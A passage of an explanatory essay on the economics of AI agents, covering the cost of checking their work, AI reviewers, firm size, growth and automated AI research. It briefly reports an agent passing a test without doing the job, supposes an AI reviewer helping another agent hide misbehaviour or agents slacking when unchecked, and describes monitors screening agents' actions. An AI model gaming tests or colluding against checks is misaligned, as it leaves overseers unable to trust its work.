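where X is the amount of code and H is the human effort that goes into reviewing and releasing it. The exponent comes from the elasticity, since (0.25 − 1)/0.25 = −3. If X and H both start at 1, Y is also 1. Doubling the code raises output to 1.21, and multiplying it by ten raises output to 1.26. Unlimited code would raise it no further than that. To get more, the company has to put more human effort into the later steps or find a way for AI to do them.

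In Eastwood's article, Demirer similarly suggests that companies move people from writing software to merging, releasing and maintaining it. The estimate of 0.25 is uncertain, because developers chose whether to adopt the tools, and software may not be typical of other work. But the researchers found no sign that adopters were pulling ahead before they started using AI.

Users can be a bottleneck too. Since mid-2025, the number of new apps has risen in three of the four marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues studied, but total use of new apps in their first three months hasn't risen in any of the four. Either many of the additional apps aren't very good, or people are slow to discover them, and the data don't show which.

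### Why companies use unchecked work

Scientific journals and conferences have a similar problem. Kostakos observes in *Ignore the Writing* (2026) that one author can now generate more plausible-looking papers in a weekend than a committee can read in a review cycle. Each paper is also harder to judge. Reviewers used to treat clear writing as a sign of careful work, but AI can write clearly about a badly designed experiment, so each reviewer can check fewer papers.

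In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) build an economic theory on this difference. In their model, more computing power makes tasks cheaper to automate, while the cost of verifying the results depends on human time and falls much more slowly. More and more tasks are therefore cheap to automate but too expensive to check. They think chatbots, AI images and short pieces of code caught on first because users can judge them in seconds.

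A company may still profit from work that it can't afford to check. Suppose each piece of work earns $100, and one piece in 50 causes $10,000 of damage. The average damage is $200 per piece, so the work does more harm than good. But if other people bear 80% of the damage, the company loses an average of only $40 per piece and makes a profit of $60, which gives it and its competitors an incentive to do the work unchecked.

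Catalini and colleagues also expect a shortage of people who can check agents' work. Most experts learned their trade by doing routine work, much of which agents can now do. A law firm that stops hiring trainees saves money this year, but in ten years it may have nobody who can spot a subtle mistake in a contract. They predict this shortage from a theory and have not measured it. The prediction also depends on how much of the checking people will have to do themselves.

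### Tests, proofs and AI reviewers

Agents could write a compiler and translate Bun with so little human review because repeating an automatic test takes almost no effort. But a test covers only what its author thought of, and an agent may find a way to pass it without doing the job, as GPT-5.6 Sol did. People then have to spend more time designing tests that are hard to cheat.

Formal proof is stricter, because a small program checks every logical step. It therefore doesn't matter whether a mathematician or an unreliable agent wrote the proof. The method used to take an enormous amount of human labour. In 2009, researchers in Australia reported that they had proved the correctness of seL4, the core of a small operating system. The proof took around 20 person-years for about 8,700 lines of code. AI agents may greatly reduce the human labour such proofs require.

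Even when a proof shows that a program meets its requirement, someone still has to check that the requirement is the right one. If a company asks for a program that always leaves a list in alphabetical order, a program that deletes the whole list meets the requirement, because an empty list is in order. For much skilled work, such as drafting a contract that serves a client's interests, nobody can write the requirement precisely enough to prove that the work meets it.

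AI reviewers can handle work of this kind, and they can read as fast as agents write. For its 2026 conference, the AI research association AAAI tried giving authors and reviewers an AI review of each paper alongside the human reviews. According to *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026), 54% of survey respondents found the AI reviews useful and 20% did not. But 49% agreed that the AI had missed points a human would probably have caught, and only 14% said the AI review had changed their view of the paper.

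In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. When only AI reviewers raised a point, it was correct 82% of the time. However, the overlap in criticisms was 21% between AI reviewers, compared with 3% between human reviewers and 5% between an AI reviewer and a human. One AI reviewer therefore added almost as much variety to a panel as another person would have, but a second or third added less.

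Agreement between AI reviewers is weak evidence that work is sound, because the reviewers may miss the same faults. The same problem arises when copies vote on an answer. If two reviewers each miss 20% of serious faults independently, only 4% get past both, but if they miss the same faults, 20% still get through. The danger is greatest when the reviewer is a copy of the agent that did the work, since whatever caused the agent's mistake may also keep the copy from noticing it. For this reason, Catalini and colleagues warn that using AI to check AI can create false confidence.

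Companies that use both human and AI reviewers have to decide which should go last. Hadfield and Koh describe a model in which it should be the reviewer with the highest ratio of the chance of correcting an error to the chance of introducing a new one. Suppose a person corrects 70% of errors but spoils 5% of correct work, a ratio of 14, while an AI system corrects 60% and spoils 2%, a ratio of 30. If 30% of the work is wrong at the start, 6.8% is wrong at the end when the AI system goes last, compared with 8.4% when the person does.

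Having a human give final approval is not always the safest arrangement. Hadfield and Koh cite a fact-checking experiment in which AI alone did better than people and AI together. But this reasoning assumes that errors are accidental, and an AI reviewer would be a poor choice for final approval if it helped another agent hide its misbehaviour.

### Who pays for mistakes

Liability rules can change a company's incentive to skip checks. If the company in the earlier example had to pay for all the damage, it would lose $100 on every unchecked piece of work and would have to check the work or stop. But stricter liability doesn't give anyone more time to check, so companies may just use fewer agents.

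The rules are also hard to write. Hadfield and Koh note that few legal systems hold people responsible for harm they could neither foresee nor prevent, and an owner who tells an agent only to make $1 million may have no idea how it will do so. Lawmakers could instead let victims sue the agent itself, as they can sue a corporation, but the agent would need its own assets for a court to seize. A government could also require agents to pass specialised training and tests before they work in law or finance, much as it licenses people.

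Catalini and colleagues expect companies to sell guarantees or insurance along with their agents' work. Insurance works well when accidents happen independently, because premiums from the many customers without accidents cover the few who have them. But a defect in a widely used model could cause thousands of customers to claim in the same week. An insurer would then need far larger reserves than it would need to cover average losses, or would have to exclude that kind of failure from coverage.

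### One person directing many agents

The time that checking takes also limits how many agents one person can direct. Suppose each agent works for T minutes before it needs her, and she then spends I minutes checking the result and giving new instructions. She can keep

(T + I) / I

agents busy. If T is 50 and I is 10, she can direct six agents. A seventh would make all of them wait for her, unless she let some of them continue unchecked.

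She can't necessarily direct more agents just because they can handle longer tasks. If an agent works for eight hours and she needs 96 minutes to check its work, she can still direct only six. If good tests cut her checking time to 20 minutes, she can direct 25. So the number rises only if checking time grows more slowly than the length of the task. The real number will be lower than the formula gives, because agents don't finish at regular intervals and switching between 25 unrelated jobs takes effort.

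She can direct many more if checking a sample is enough. If she picks 60 pieces of work at random and finds nothing wrong, she can be about 95% sure that fewer than 5% of all the pieces are faulty, whether her agents have produced a thousand pieces or a million. This is good enough for product descriptions but not for bank transfers, where one mistake in ten thousand may cost more than the rest of the work is worth. Sampling also fails if the agents can tell which pieces she will check, just as human workers in Calvo and Wellisz's model slack off when they know nobody is watching.

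With a thousand agents, she will probably have to put some in charge of the others and read their reports. She is then more like a shareholder than a manager. Patel himself expects this to worsen the principal-agent problem, because the AI managers would know everything about the company and the shareholders almost nothing. To check the reports, she has to read some of the original work, and she can't read any more of it in a day than she could with six agents.

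## Firm size, wages and growth when skilled work can be copied

Any company can rent the same AI agents as its competitors, so a firm that learns to direct a thousand of them well may not stay ahead for long. The others will learn to do the same, all of them will produce more, and the price of their work will fall. The effect on firms and on people's pay therefore depends on the whole industry. Imas and colleagues modelled such an industry, in which the number of people with each skill is fixed but any firm can rent as many copies of an AI agent as it wants at a constant price.

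### Why a firm has a best size

The model separates competence at tasks such as coding and writing from coordination, which covers understanding colleagues, sharing information and working towards the same goal. Greater competence raises output per worker by the same proportion whatever the firm's size. Coordination determines how output per worker changes as the firm grows.

In the main example, six coders each score 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and six writers score the reverse. A firm's competence is the harmonic mean of its workers' average scores at the two tasks, so a low average at either task lowers it sharply. A coder or a writer working alone has a competence of 1.8. A team with equal numbers of coders and writers averages 5 at both tasks, so its competence is 5.

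If a firm has m workers, competence L and average coordination y, each worker produces

L × e^(1.75m/(1 + m)) × (1 + m)^(y − 1)

The middle factor is the gain from dividing up the work, which rises quickly at first and then levels off. The last factor is the cost of having more colleagues, which keeps growing as long as y is below 1. Output per worker is highest when the firm's size is

m* = 1.75/(1 − y) − 1

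| Coordination (y) | Best firm size | Output per worker at that size, if competence is 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 3.4 | 10.7 |
| 0.75 | 6 | 13.8 |
| 0.9 | 16.5 | 19.6 |
| 0.99 | 174 | 27.1 |
| 1 | no limit | approaches 28.8 |
| Above 1 | no limit | grows without limit |

The formula for the best firm size doesn't include competence, so if every worker became twice as good at coding and writing, output would double in every row but firms would stay the same size. Better coordination (a higher y) makes firms larger, and small improvements have a greater effect as y approaches 1. Raising y from 0.9 to 0.99 makes the best firm about ten times as large. When y is 1 or more, a larger firm always produces more per worker than a smaller one. Imas and colleagues cite estimates of 0.48 to 0.68 for today's agents, which would make the best team between two and five copies, though these estimates ignore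 the time a team can save.

The coders and writers in the example have a coordination of 0.75, so the twelve do best in two firms of six. Each unit they produce sells for 0.30, so each person earns 4.13, where 1 is the cost of renting an AI copy for the same period. Outside the industry they could earn only 0.25. They earn so much more inside it because buyers want more than twelve people can produce.

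The example then adds two coordinators, who score 1 at both tasks but have coordination of 0.97. A coordinator would earn 0.70 working alone. In a team of seven, she makes everyone else more productive and earns 2.41, although she would rank last on any test of individual skill.

### Four levels of AI ability

Imas and colleagues start with what they call minimal AGI, an AI about as capable as the average person in the example working alone. Its copies do best in firms of about seven, where each produces about 5 units. A copy costs 1, so a unit costs about 0.20, and competition lowers the market price from 0.30 to roughly that level.

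All fourteen people keep their jobs, because their mixed teams still produce 13 units per person. But the specialists' pay falls from 4.15 to 2.90 and the coordinators' from 2.41 to 1.30, because buyers no longer depend on them and they lose much of the extra pay that came from being scarce.

A supercompetent AI is better than every person at both tasks but no better at coordination. Its firms still have about seven members, but each copy produces much more. The specialists move to a smaller market, where demand runs out at 200 units, and earn 0.39. The coordinators join the AI firms and earn 0.48, because helping very capable copies work together is now worth more than coding or writing.

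A supercooperative AI has coordination above 1 but only modest task skills. In a very large market, one giant AI firm takes over production because its cost per unit keeps falling as it grows. The smaller market can't absorb enough output for this to happen, so human and mixed firms survive there. Every specialist keeps her job, but some coordinators lose theirs because the AI does their work.

A superintelligent AI has both advantages. A giant AI firm again supplies the large market. Specialists still find work in the small market because their pay falls far enough to make them worth hiring, but coordinators have no jobs left. This result applies only to an AI that has just become superintelligent, and Imas and colleagues don't work out what happens to employment if it improves further.

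A coordinator would therefore gain relative to a specialist if AI improved mainly at tasks, and lose if it improved mainly at teamwork.

### Gradual and sudden job losses

In the model, people can lose their jobs in two ways. A firm that employs both people and copies can gradually replace the people, or AI firms can undercut firms of people and put them out of business. Imas and colleagues illustrate both with a version of the example in which people could earn 1 elsewhere, which is also what a copy costs.

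In a mixed firm whose copies have a coordination of 0.96, employment of specialists falls smoothly from 4.58 to zero as the copies' task scores rise from about 3 to 3.3. (The model allows fractions of a person.)

In the sudden case, the copies score 4 at both tasks, below the human teams' average of 5. In a firm of the best size, the formula gives 12.2 units per copy at a coordination of 0.80 and 13.7 at 0.85, compared with 13.8 per specialist. If coordination improves slightly more, AI firms become cheaper and all twelve specialists lose their jobs at once. The copies are still worse than the human teams at coding and writing, so no one could have foreseen the job losses from a benchmark that measured only those skills.

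A human advantage in coordination can also preserve jobs that people would otherwise lose. In a version with one kind of worker and gradual replacement, people leave the industry once

h + (y_H − y_M) × ln(1 + m*) ≤ w/r

Here h is a person's skill at her best task relative to a copy's, y_H and y_M are the coordination of people and machines, m* is the best size of an AI-only firm, and w/r is what she could earn elsewhere divided by the cost of a copy. In this version, dividing up work brings smaller gains, so 0.5 replaces 1.75 in the formula for m*. Suppose she is half as good as a copy at everything, y_H is 0.95, and she could earn 0.6 times the cost of a copy elsewhere. If y_M is 0.80, the left side is 0.64 and she keeps her job. If y_M rises to 0.90, the left side falls to 0.58 and she loses it.

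These results all follow from the model's assumptions, and Imas and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, say repeatedly that the results are not forecasts. They call their output formula "a little 'ad hoc'", and a different formula would give different firm sizes. The assumption of a constant rental price matters most for the giant firm, because a real company that tried to rent most of the world's chips would drive up their price. Imas and colleagues say that regulation, competition among AI providers, limited capacity and rigid supply contracts would probably prevent such a firm from emerging.

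Even in the model, the giant firm may not keep its huge workforce, because once its agents coordinate well enough, fewer of them can produce everything customers want to buy.

### Larger firms or smaller ones

Dwarkesh Patel's automated company is close to the supercooperative case. In *What fully automated firms will look like*, he asks why a firm that can copy any worker would pay another company's profit margin, and whether the first fully automated firm might absorb the whole economy. He expects firms to become much larger but doesn't think a single giant is inevitable. A company can plan badly for years without noticing, and it learns of its mistakes through profits and losses in a market. A company that makes more of what it uses has fewer of its plans tested this way.

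He also expects companies to compete over things that are harder to copy than labour. General Motors could hire or copy engineers as good as Tesla's, but it would still lack the millions of hours of driving data that Tesla uses to train its cars.

Klein and Wieczorek expect many firms to shrink. Like the telephone in Coase's analysis, AI makes it cheaper both to organise work inside a firm and to buy it from outside. They think buying will be the better option where knowledge changes quickly, as in law, medicine and software. Suppose it costs $1 million a year to keep an agent up to date with tax law. A company that does this for itself pays the whole amount, while a specialist with 200 clients can spread the cost at $5,000 per client. In logistics and manufacturing, where knowledge changes more slowly, they expect firms to grow. Overall, they predict a few very large companies that connect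 customers with agents, many small specialists, and fewer firms in between.

This works only if checking stays easy. The customer can run standard tests on each specialist agent's part of a job, but sometimes every part must also be consistent with every other. The number of comparisons can then grow much faster than the number of agents, as the number of pairs does in a growing team. Klein and Wieczorek therefore expect their system to suit research and marketing, but to fail for a bank's central accounts. They have not tested the theory on data from firms.

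In a third theory, the effect on firm size depends on how much the AI knows. *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2024) builds on Garicano's hierarchies, in which workers handle routine problems and pass the hard ones to experts. It assumes that computing power is plentiful compared with human time and that every AI agent has the same knowledge.

If the AI knows about as much as an ordinary worker, the best experts stop helping people and supervise AI agents instead. Human workers have to take their questions to less knowledgeable experts, some of whom used to be workers. Firms become smaller and less productive. The least knowledgeable people lose out because they compete with AI and get worse help, while the most knowledgeable gain because they can apply what they know to far more problems.

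If the AI has as much knowledge as an expert, it can answer the workers' questions itself. Firms become larger and more productive. This time the least knowledgeable people gain too, because expert help has become cheap. The people in the middle, who were only just good enough to be experts, go back to routine work and lose their advantage.

The result changes again if the AI can only give advice, either because it can't work alone or because the law forbids it to. The least knowledgeable people then gain the most, since the AI helps them without competing for their jobs, but the economy produces less in total. A government that reserved certain work for humans would therefore give up some output for more equal pay. Ide and Talamàs think the difference between AI that only advises and AI that works alone explains why AI assistants help beginners most in experiments, while many firms report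 that AI replaces less skilled staff.

### Labour that grows like capital

Whether firms become larger or smaller, the economy could grow much faster if companies could build workers the way they build machines. In a common textbook formula, output is proportional to K^(1/3) × L^(2/3), where K is capital, such as machines and buildings, and L is labour. Doubling capital alone raises output by only 26%. Doubling both doubles output, but the human workforce takes decades to double.

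If AI agents could do the workers' jobs, chips would count as labour as well as capital, and investment could increase both. The yearly growth rate would then be

s × (Y/K) − d

where s is the share of output that the economy invests, Y/K is the yearly output from each dollar of capital, and d is the share of capital that wears out. Suppose an economy invests 25% of its output and loses 5% of its capital a year. If each dollar of capital produces 33 cents, growth is about 3%. But if cheap AI labour raised that to $1, and 10% of the capital wore out because chips age quickly, growth would be 15%, and the economy would double every five years.

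Growth could keep accelerating if agents also did research. Everyone can use a new idea at once, so doubling the workers and machines while also improving the technology more than doubles output. The extra output pays for more agents, which find more ideas. Human populations once grew in a similar loop, in which better farming fed more people and more people had more ideas. That loop weakened when richer parents began to have fewer children, but a company with more money can buy more chips as long as someone makes them.

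In *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu review the arguments and find that growth models consistently predict explosive growth, roughly ten times as fast as today's, if AI can replace people in most or all tasks. They are more cautious themselves, and think explosive growth by the end of the century is about as likely as not if AI automates nearly everything.

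In a 2024 paper, Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh modelled how wages and output change as AI takes over increasingly complex tasks. If there is a limit to how complex tasks can be, AI eventually does all of them, output grows very quickly and wages collapse. If people can always find enough work that is still too complex for AI, wages may rise forever. Wages can also fall before full automation if AI takes over tasks faster than companies build the capital that makes the remaining workers productive.

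### Weak links

The main objection, made by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones in 2017, is that a few tasks AI can't do may hold back all the others. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) summarises their argument as follows: replacing researchers with AI could in principle make growth explode, but the sectors that are hardest to improve would keep growth bounded.

When AI increases the work done in only some tasks, how much the other tasks hold back output depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Suppose the elasticity between tasks is one half and all tasks matter equally. If AI multiplies the work done in a share p of tasks by s, and the work done in the other tasks stays the same, output rises by the factor in Amdahl's law, 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s), where p is a share of tasks rather than of time.

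| Share of tasks AI can do | AI does ten times as much | AI does an unlimited amount | Unlimited, and people move to the remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 | 4 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 10 | 100 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 100 | 10,000 |

Unlimited AI labour in half of all tasks would only double output, and in 90% of tasks it would raise output only tenfold, because an economy with unlimited free translation and programming would still need people to lay pipes and look after patients.

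The last column is much higher because it assumes people can move to the tasks AI hasn't taken over. If AI takes over half of the tasks, twice as many people can work on each remaining one, so output quadruples. But these gains would take years of retraining, and some people could never make the move.

The increase in output depends heavily on the elasticity of substitution between tasks. With unlimited AI labour in half of all tasks and no workers moving between tasks, output rises 16-fold instead of twofold if the elasticity is 0.8. At 1 or above, output has no ceiling. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, cite an estimate of 0.4 to 0.5 for the elasticity between capital and labour. The elasticity between tasks can differ from this, because companies can respond to expensive labour by automating more tasks.

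Using American data, Jones and Tonetti estimate that if businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 but kept improving the machines they already used, productivity growth up to 2023 would have been 87% lower. Better machines for the same tasks soon stop helping much, because the other tasks limit output. Most growth came from moving more tasks from people, who improve slowly, to machines, whose productivity rose at least three percentage points a year faster.

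The paper uses ChatGPT's Deep Research to decide which tasks businesses had automated each year, and describes this step as "heroic". It is also a preliminary draft whose numbers may change.

They then simulated the future with a model in which automation also speeds up research. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth keeps accelerating for at least fifty years but reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as quickly as the computer industry has, income becomes infinite around 2060. This is impossible in a real economy, so the result means only that growth accelerates until the model breaks down. Even in this scenario, growth explodes only when AI takes over the last weak links. Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, illustrates weak links with computers that invert matrices very quickly while people still have to decide which matrix to invert.

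Sceptics of the weak-link argument mostly disagree about how soon the last links will be automated. In *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), the blogger Bayesian Investor puts growth in Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario at 13% by 2040 but predicts at least 30%, expecting automation to come earlier. *Bridging Distant Ideas* describes a 2026 model by Davidson and colleagues in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation spreads fast enough.

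Erdil and Besiroglu argue that even if regulation or a preference for human service keeps AI out of large parts of the economy, output can still rise enormously before it reaches a ceiling. If AI took over 90% of tasks within twenty years and raised output tenfold, growth would average about 12% a year over that period. Weak links would eventually end this rapid growth.

### What sets pay in the long run

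Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, examines what happens if AI can eventually do every kind of work and computing power keeps growing. He distinguishes bottleneck work, such as producing energy and food, from supplementary work, such as crafts or hospitality. The economy could still grow without supplementary work. In his model, computers end up doing every kind of bottleneck work, alone or alongside people, and some of the supplementary work may be left to people.

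An employer then values a worker by the computing power she saves. Her wage approaches

A × c

where c is the computing power needed to do her work and A is what one unit of computing power adds to output. If it takes four chips to do an architect's job, and each chip could earn $20,000 a year doing something else, she can earn about $80,000. People in supplementary work that AI could do but doesn't earn less than this, because otherwise an employer would use the chips.

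A skill's value therefore depends on how much computing power AI needs to do the same work, rather than on how few people have the skill. A rare specialist loses most of her advantage if AI can do her work with few chips, while someone with an ordinary job can earn a lot if AI needs an enormous amount of computing power to do it.

In Hanson's world of uploads, copying drives a lawyer's wage down to the lowest income that a copy will accept. Restrepo's result is milder for people because chips stay valuable as long as they have other useful work to do. He finds that average wages end up higher than before such AI existed but stop growing, while output grows as fast as computing power. Suppose an economy produces $100, of which workers receive $60. If it later produces $10,000 and workers receive $100, they are two-thirds better off, but their share of income has fallen from 60% to 1%, and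 almost all the rest goes to the owners of the chips.

In Restrepo's model, growth never becomes infinite, even when AI does all the research, unlike in Jones and Tonetti's faster scenario. Growth could also be slower than Restrepo predicts if land or rare minerals became scarce, because more computing power doesn't create more of them. Averages can also hide large losses, especially for people whose work turns out to need little computing power. Restrepo, who sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, describes where wages end up but says little about how they get there.

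Pay could rise and fall as AI improves. In one of Imas and colleagues' simulations, better AI first raises the pay of people who coordinate well, because it makes firms larger. Their pay falls later, as the AI itself gets better at coordinating. If firms had kept the same size and mix of workers, the coordinators' pay would have fallen from the start.

### Firms and jobs by late 2026

Most firms now use AI, but few have noticed a large effect. Ivan Yotzov and colleagues reported in early 2026 on a survey of almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70% of the firms used AI, but more than 80% said it had not changed their employment or productivity over the previous three years. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and reduce employment by 0.7% over the next three years. These figures don't measure profits, and executives may not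 know how much AI has contributed.

Pay has changed little too. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found that only 3% to 7% of the time Danish workers saved with chatbots showed up in their pay. At that rate, someone who saves an hour in a 40-hour week would get a raise of less than 0.2%. Most of their evidence comes from before companies began to use agents, so it may be a poor guide to the effects of agents.

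Young workers seem to have done worse. In August 2026, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen updated their US study and found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen 19% behind that of their peers. Imas and colleagues cite other studies with smaller estimates, down to 7.7%. The decline came mostly from firms hiring fewer beginners, whose starting pay also fell by 4.2%. Senior workers' employment and pay held steady or improved.

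This is roughly what Ide and Talamàs predict for an AI that knows as much as an ordinary worker. In Imas and colleagues' model, beginners also lose first, because their abilities are closest to the AI's, while experienced people still coordinate better. But higher interest rates and the end of the hiring boom after the pandemic also hurt young people looking for technology jobs, and researchers can't completely separate their effects from AI's.

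New firms built around AI employ 25% fewer people than other startups of the same age, according to research that Imas and colleagues cite. They also have fewer levels of management, and the shares of beginners and managers on their staff are each about 15% lower. In a separate experiment, individuals working with AI produced work as good as that of two-person teams without it. If an AI startup earned as much as its peers with 25% fewer people, its revenue per employee would be a third higher. But it may have fewer people because it sells less, or because it makes a kind of software that never needed many employees.

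Some very small firms have very high revenue per employee. Klein and Wieczorek cite an estimate that Midjourney, which makes an AI image generator, had $200 million in revenue with fewer than 40 employees, or at least $5 million each. Midjourney is unusually successful, though, and software firms could be tiny before AI agents existed. WhatsApp had about 55 employees and more than 450 million users when Facebook bought it in 2014.

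Smaller startups don't show which theory of firm size is right, because all three predict them. Klein and Wieczorek expect them in a fast-changing field like software, Ide and Talamàs expect them while AI knows only as much as ordinary workers, and Imas and colleagues expect them while agents coordinate poorly. If agents became much better at coordinating, the theories would be easier to tell apart, because Imas and colleagues would expect giant firms in large markets, while Klein and Wieczorek would still expect small specialists wherever knowledge changes quickly.

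The losses have been clearest on freelance websites, where there were fewer jobs and freelancers earned less after chatbots appeared, and the remaining jobs became more complex. A freelance translator is in effect a one-person firm, with no colleagues whose work would suffer without her, so a client can replace her as soon as AI translation is good enough and costs less.

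## Research races and the concentration of power

Hundreds of thousands of people translate for a living, so a company that runs a thousand copies of a translation agent barely changes the supply of translators. But the leading AI companies probably employ only a few thousand researchers between them, so a thousand more good ones would make a large difference. Epoch AI's median estimate of 7 million digital workers is about 0.2% of the world's workforce. If 1% of them could do AI research as well as these companies' current researchers, those 70,000 digital workers would outnumber the human researchers many times over.

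GPT-5 couldn't do that work. If a later model can, AI research will differ from other fields that are short of experts, because its results can increase the number of copies of the model.

### How copies could lead to more copies

Suppose a company has enough chips to run 10,000 copies of an AI agent that does AI research, and in a year they find algorithms that halve the computing power each copy needs. The same chips can then run 20,000 copies. The next halving will probably take more research, because the copies have already found the easiest improvements. If it takes 1.5 times as much, 20,000 copies finish it in nine months, and the halving after that takes even less time. If it takes three times as much, they need a year and a half, so progress slows down even though the copies do all the work.

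The copies might instead make the next model more capable, which has a similar effect if a better model does better research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls it full recursive self-improvement when AI systems build their own successors. In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good thought that a machine cleverer than any person would certainly set off an "intelligence explosion". But as the example shows, replacing every researcher isn't enough to cause one if each discovery makes the next much harder.

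The example also assumes that 20,000 copies do twice as much research as 10,000. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) argues that economists' usual models wrongly allow research to speed up without limit as researchers are added. He imagines trying to double a robot factory's productivity. No number of today's engineers could do it in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over.

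AI research has similar delays when each experiment depends on the result of the last. Copies of a model also have to avoid repeating each other's work. Trammell suggests that copies would share the same biases, so a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than Einstein and Niels Bohr did.

Better tools can let more copies work usefully together. For example, an accurate simulator would let the robot factory's engineers test many changes at once. Trammell concludes that if such tools improve as fast as the number of copies grows, the usual forecasts of an explosion still hold. If the tools improve more slowly, the explosion takes longer, and if they improve much more slowly, research speeds up once and then grows at a steady rate. Nobody has measured which of these is likely. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same research problem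 for a fixed time, to see when extra agents stop helping.

Experiments also need chips. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an estimate that 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went into experiments and 10% into final training runs. A company that moves chips from experiments to running more copies of an AI agent will have more ideas but less capacity to test them. It can buy more chips, but can put them to use only as fast as builders add data centres. In the first three months of 2026, local opposition stopped at least 20 data-centre projects in the United States.

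### What agents contributed to AI research in 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic said that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on its main internal platform at any one time. If that many agents ran all year, they would work as many hours as about 130,000 full-time employees, though an hour of an agent's time may be worth much more or less than an hour of a person's.

The company also estimated that its model Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the figure uses a scale from Epoch AI. An AI "leads" when it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At the level below, it does large parts of the task under close direction. More than 90% of the work was at one of these two levels, and none was at the top level, where the AI would find a problem, solve it and put the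 solution into use without human involvement.

The share of work Claude leads had risen from less than 1% in February, according to Mint, while The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* gives 1% in March. The rise is very fast either way, but Anthropic called the index a prototype. It calculated the figures from internal records such as Slack messages and acknowledged that its own models made the ratings. The tasks Claude leads may also be less important than those people lead.

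People at Anthropic can review only a tiny fraction of what the agents do. An automatic monitor screens every action before an agent takes it. In August it blocked more than 20,000 decisions, or about one in 47,000. A second system flags about 100,000 records a week for further automatic review and sends about 50 of them to a person. Human review of code has also become a bottleneck, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

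OpenAI said in the same month that it had built an "automated research intern", its term for a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a person worked. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed someone to step in at least once, and high-level planning was only a tiny share of the text the agents wrote.

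OpenAI's researchers use agents heavily despite these limits. The median researcher used more than $600 of tokens a day at list prices, or about $138,000 over 230 working days. The heaviest tenth each used more than $7,000 a day, or $1.6 million a year, which is far more than most of them can earn in salary. OpenAI doesn't pay list prices for its own models, so these figures don't prove that the agents are worth the money. But the chips could have served paying customers or run experiments instead, so the company evidently thinks the agents are useful.

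### Two rejected papers

Most tests of AI research give agents a number to improve, such as the time it takes to train a small model, and agents have beaten human experts at several of these. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on more open-ended questions. They took the main question from each of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave it to agents running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of model use and extra money for chips. The researchers who wrote the papers then reviewed what the agents wrote.

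The agents did all the engineering without help, but both authors rejected the results, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as findings. They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours. They asked AI reviewers for comments dozens of times and never received a recommendation to accept. They responded to the comments mostly by adding caveats, when they should have changed the research.

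NeurIPS reviewers are also inconsistent. When the conference had two committees judge the same papers, about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected on a second review. The authors in this test also knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. But they had spent months on these questions, and the scores were not close to acceptance. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the two tests with GPT-5.6 Sol and got similar results.

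Two papers are too few to establish how often agents fail at open-ended research, and newer models may do better. But the test suggests that more copies would not have helped much, because the agents left more than half of their budget for model use unspent. They lacked the judgment to see what else was worth doing with it.

Anthropic's evidence is more favourable to the agents. Cunningham and colleagues report that when the company compared its models' research decisions with those of human researchers, Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time, up from 50% for models released in 2025. Choosing the next step in someone else's project is easier than running a project for a week, so an agent could do well in this comparison and still write a paper that deserves rejection.

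### Whether the loop sustains itself

Cunningham and colleagues worked out how strong the loop would have to be for AI progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips. They multiply three numbers:

- how much faster algorithms improve when research effort grows faster
- how much research effort grows when a model becomes more capable
- how much more capable models become when algorithms improve

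If the product is above 1, each round of improvement leads to a larger one. If it is below 1, the rounds get smaller.

They put the first number at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They measure ability with Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks, and put the third number at about 6.5. The second number therefore has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that a model that scores one point higher has to make research about 15% more productive.

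To estimate the actual figure, they compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. The earlier model had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. More recently, Anthropic's staff said in a survey that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, since 1.09^16 is roughly 4. A rate of 15% a point would have required about a ninefold gain.

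With 9%, the product is about 0.6, so a 10% improvement in algorithms would lead to a further 6%, then 3.6%, and so on, adding up to about 25% in total. This is a large gain for a company that can capture it, but the successive improvements shrink towards zero unless people or new chips add to them.

The fourfold figure is probably too high. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* warns that people find it hard to judge such effects on their own work. It also notes that AI research could speed up substantially before it is fully automated. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd thinks AI has made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress greatly.

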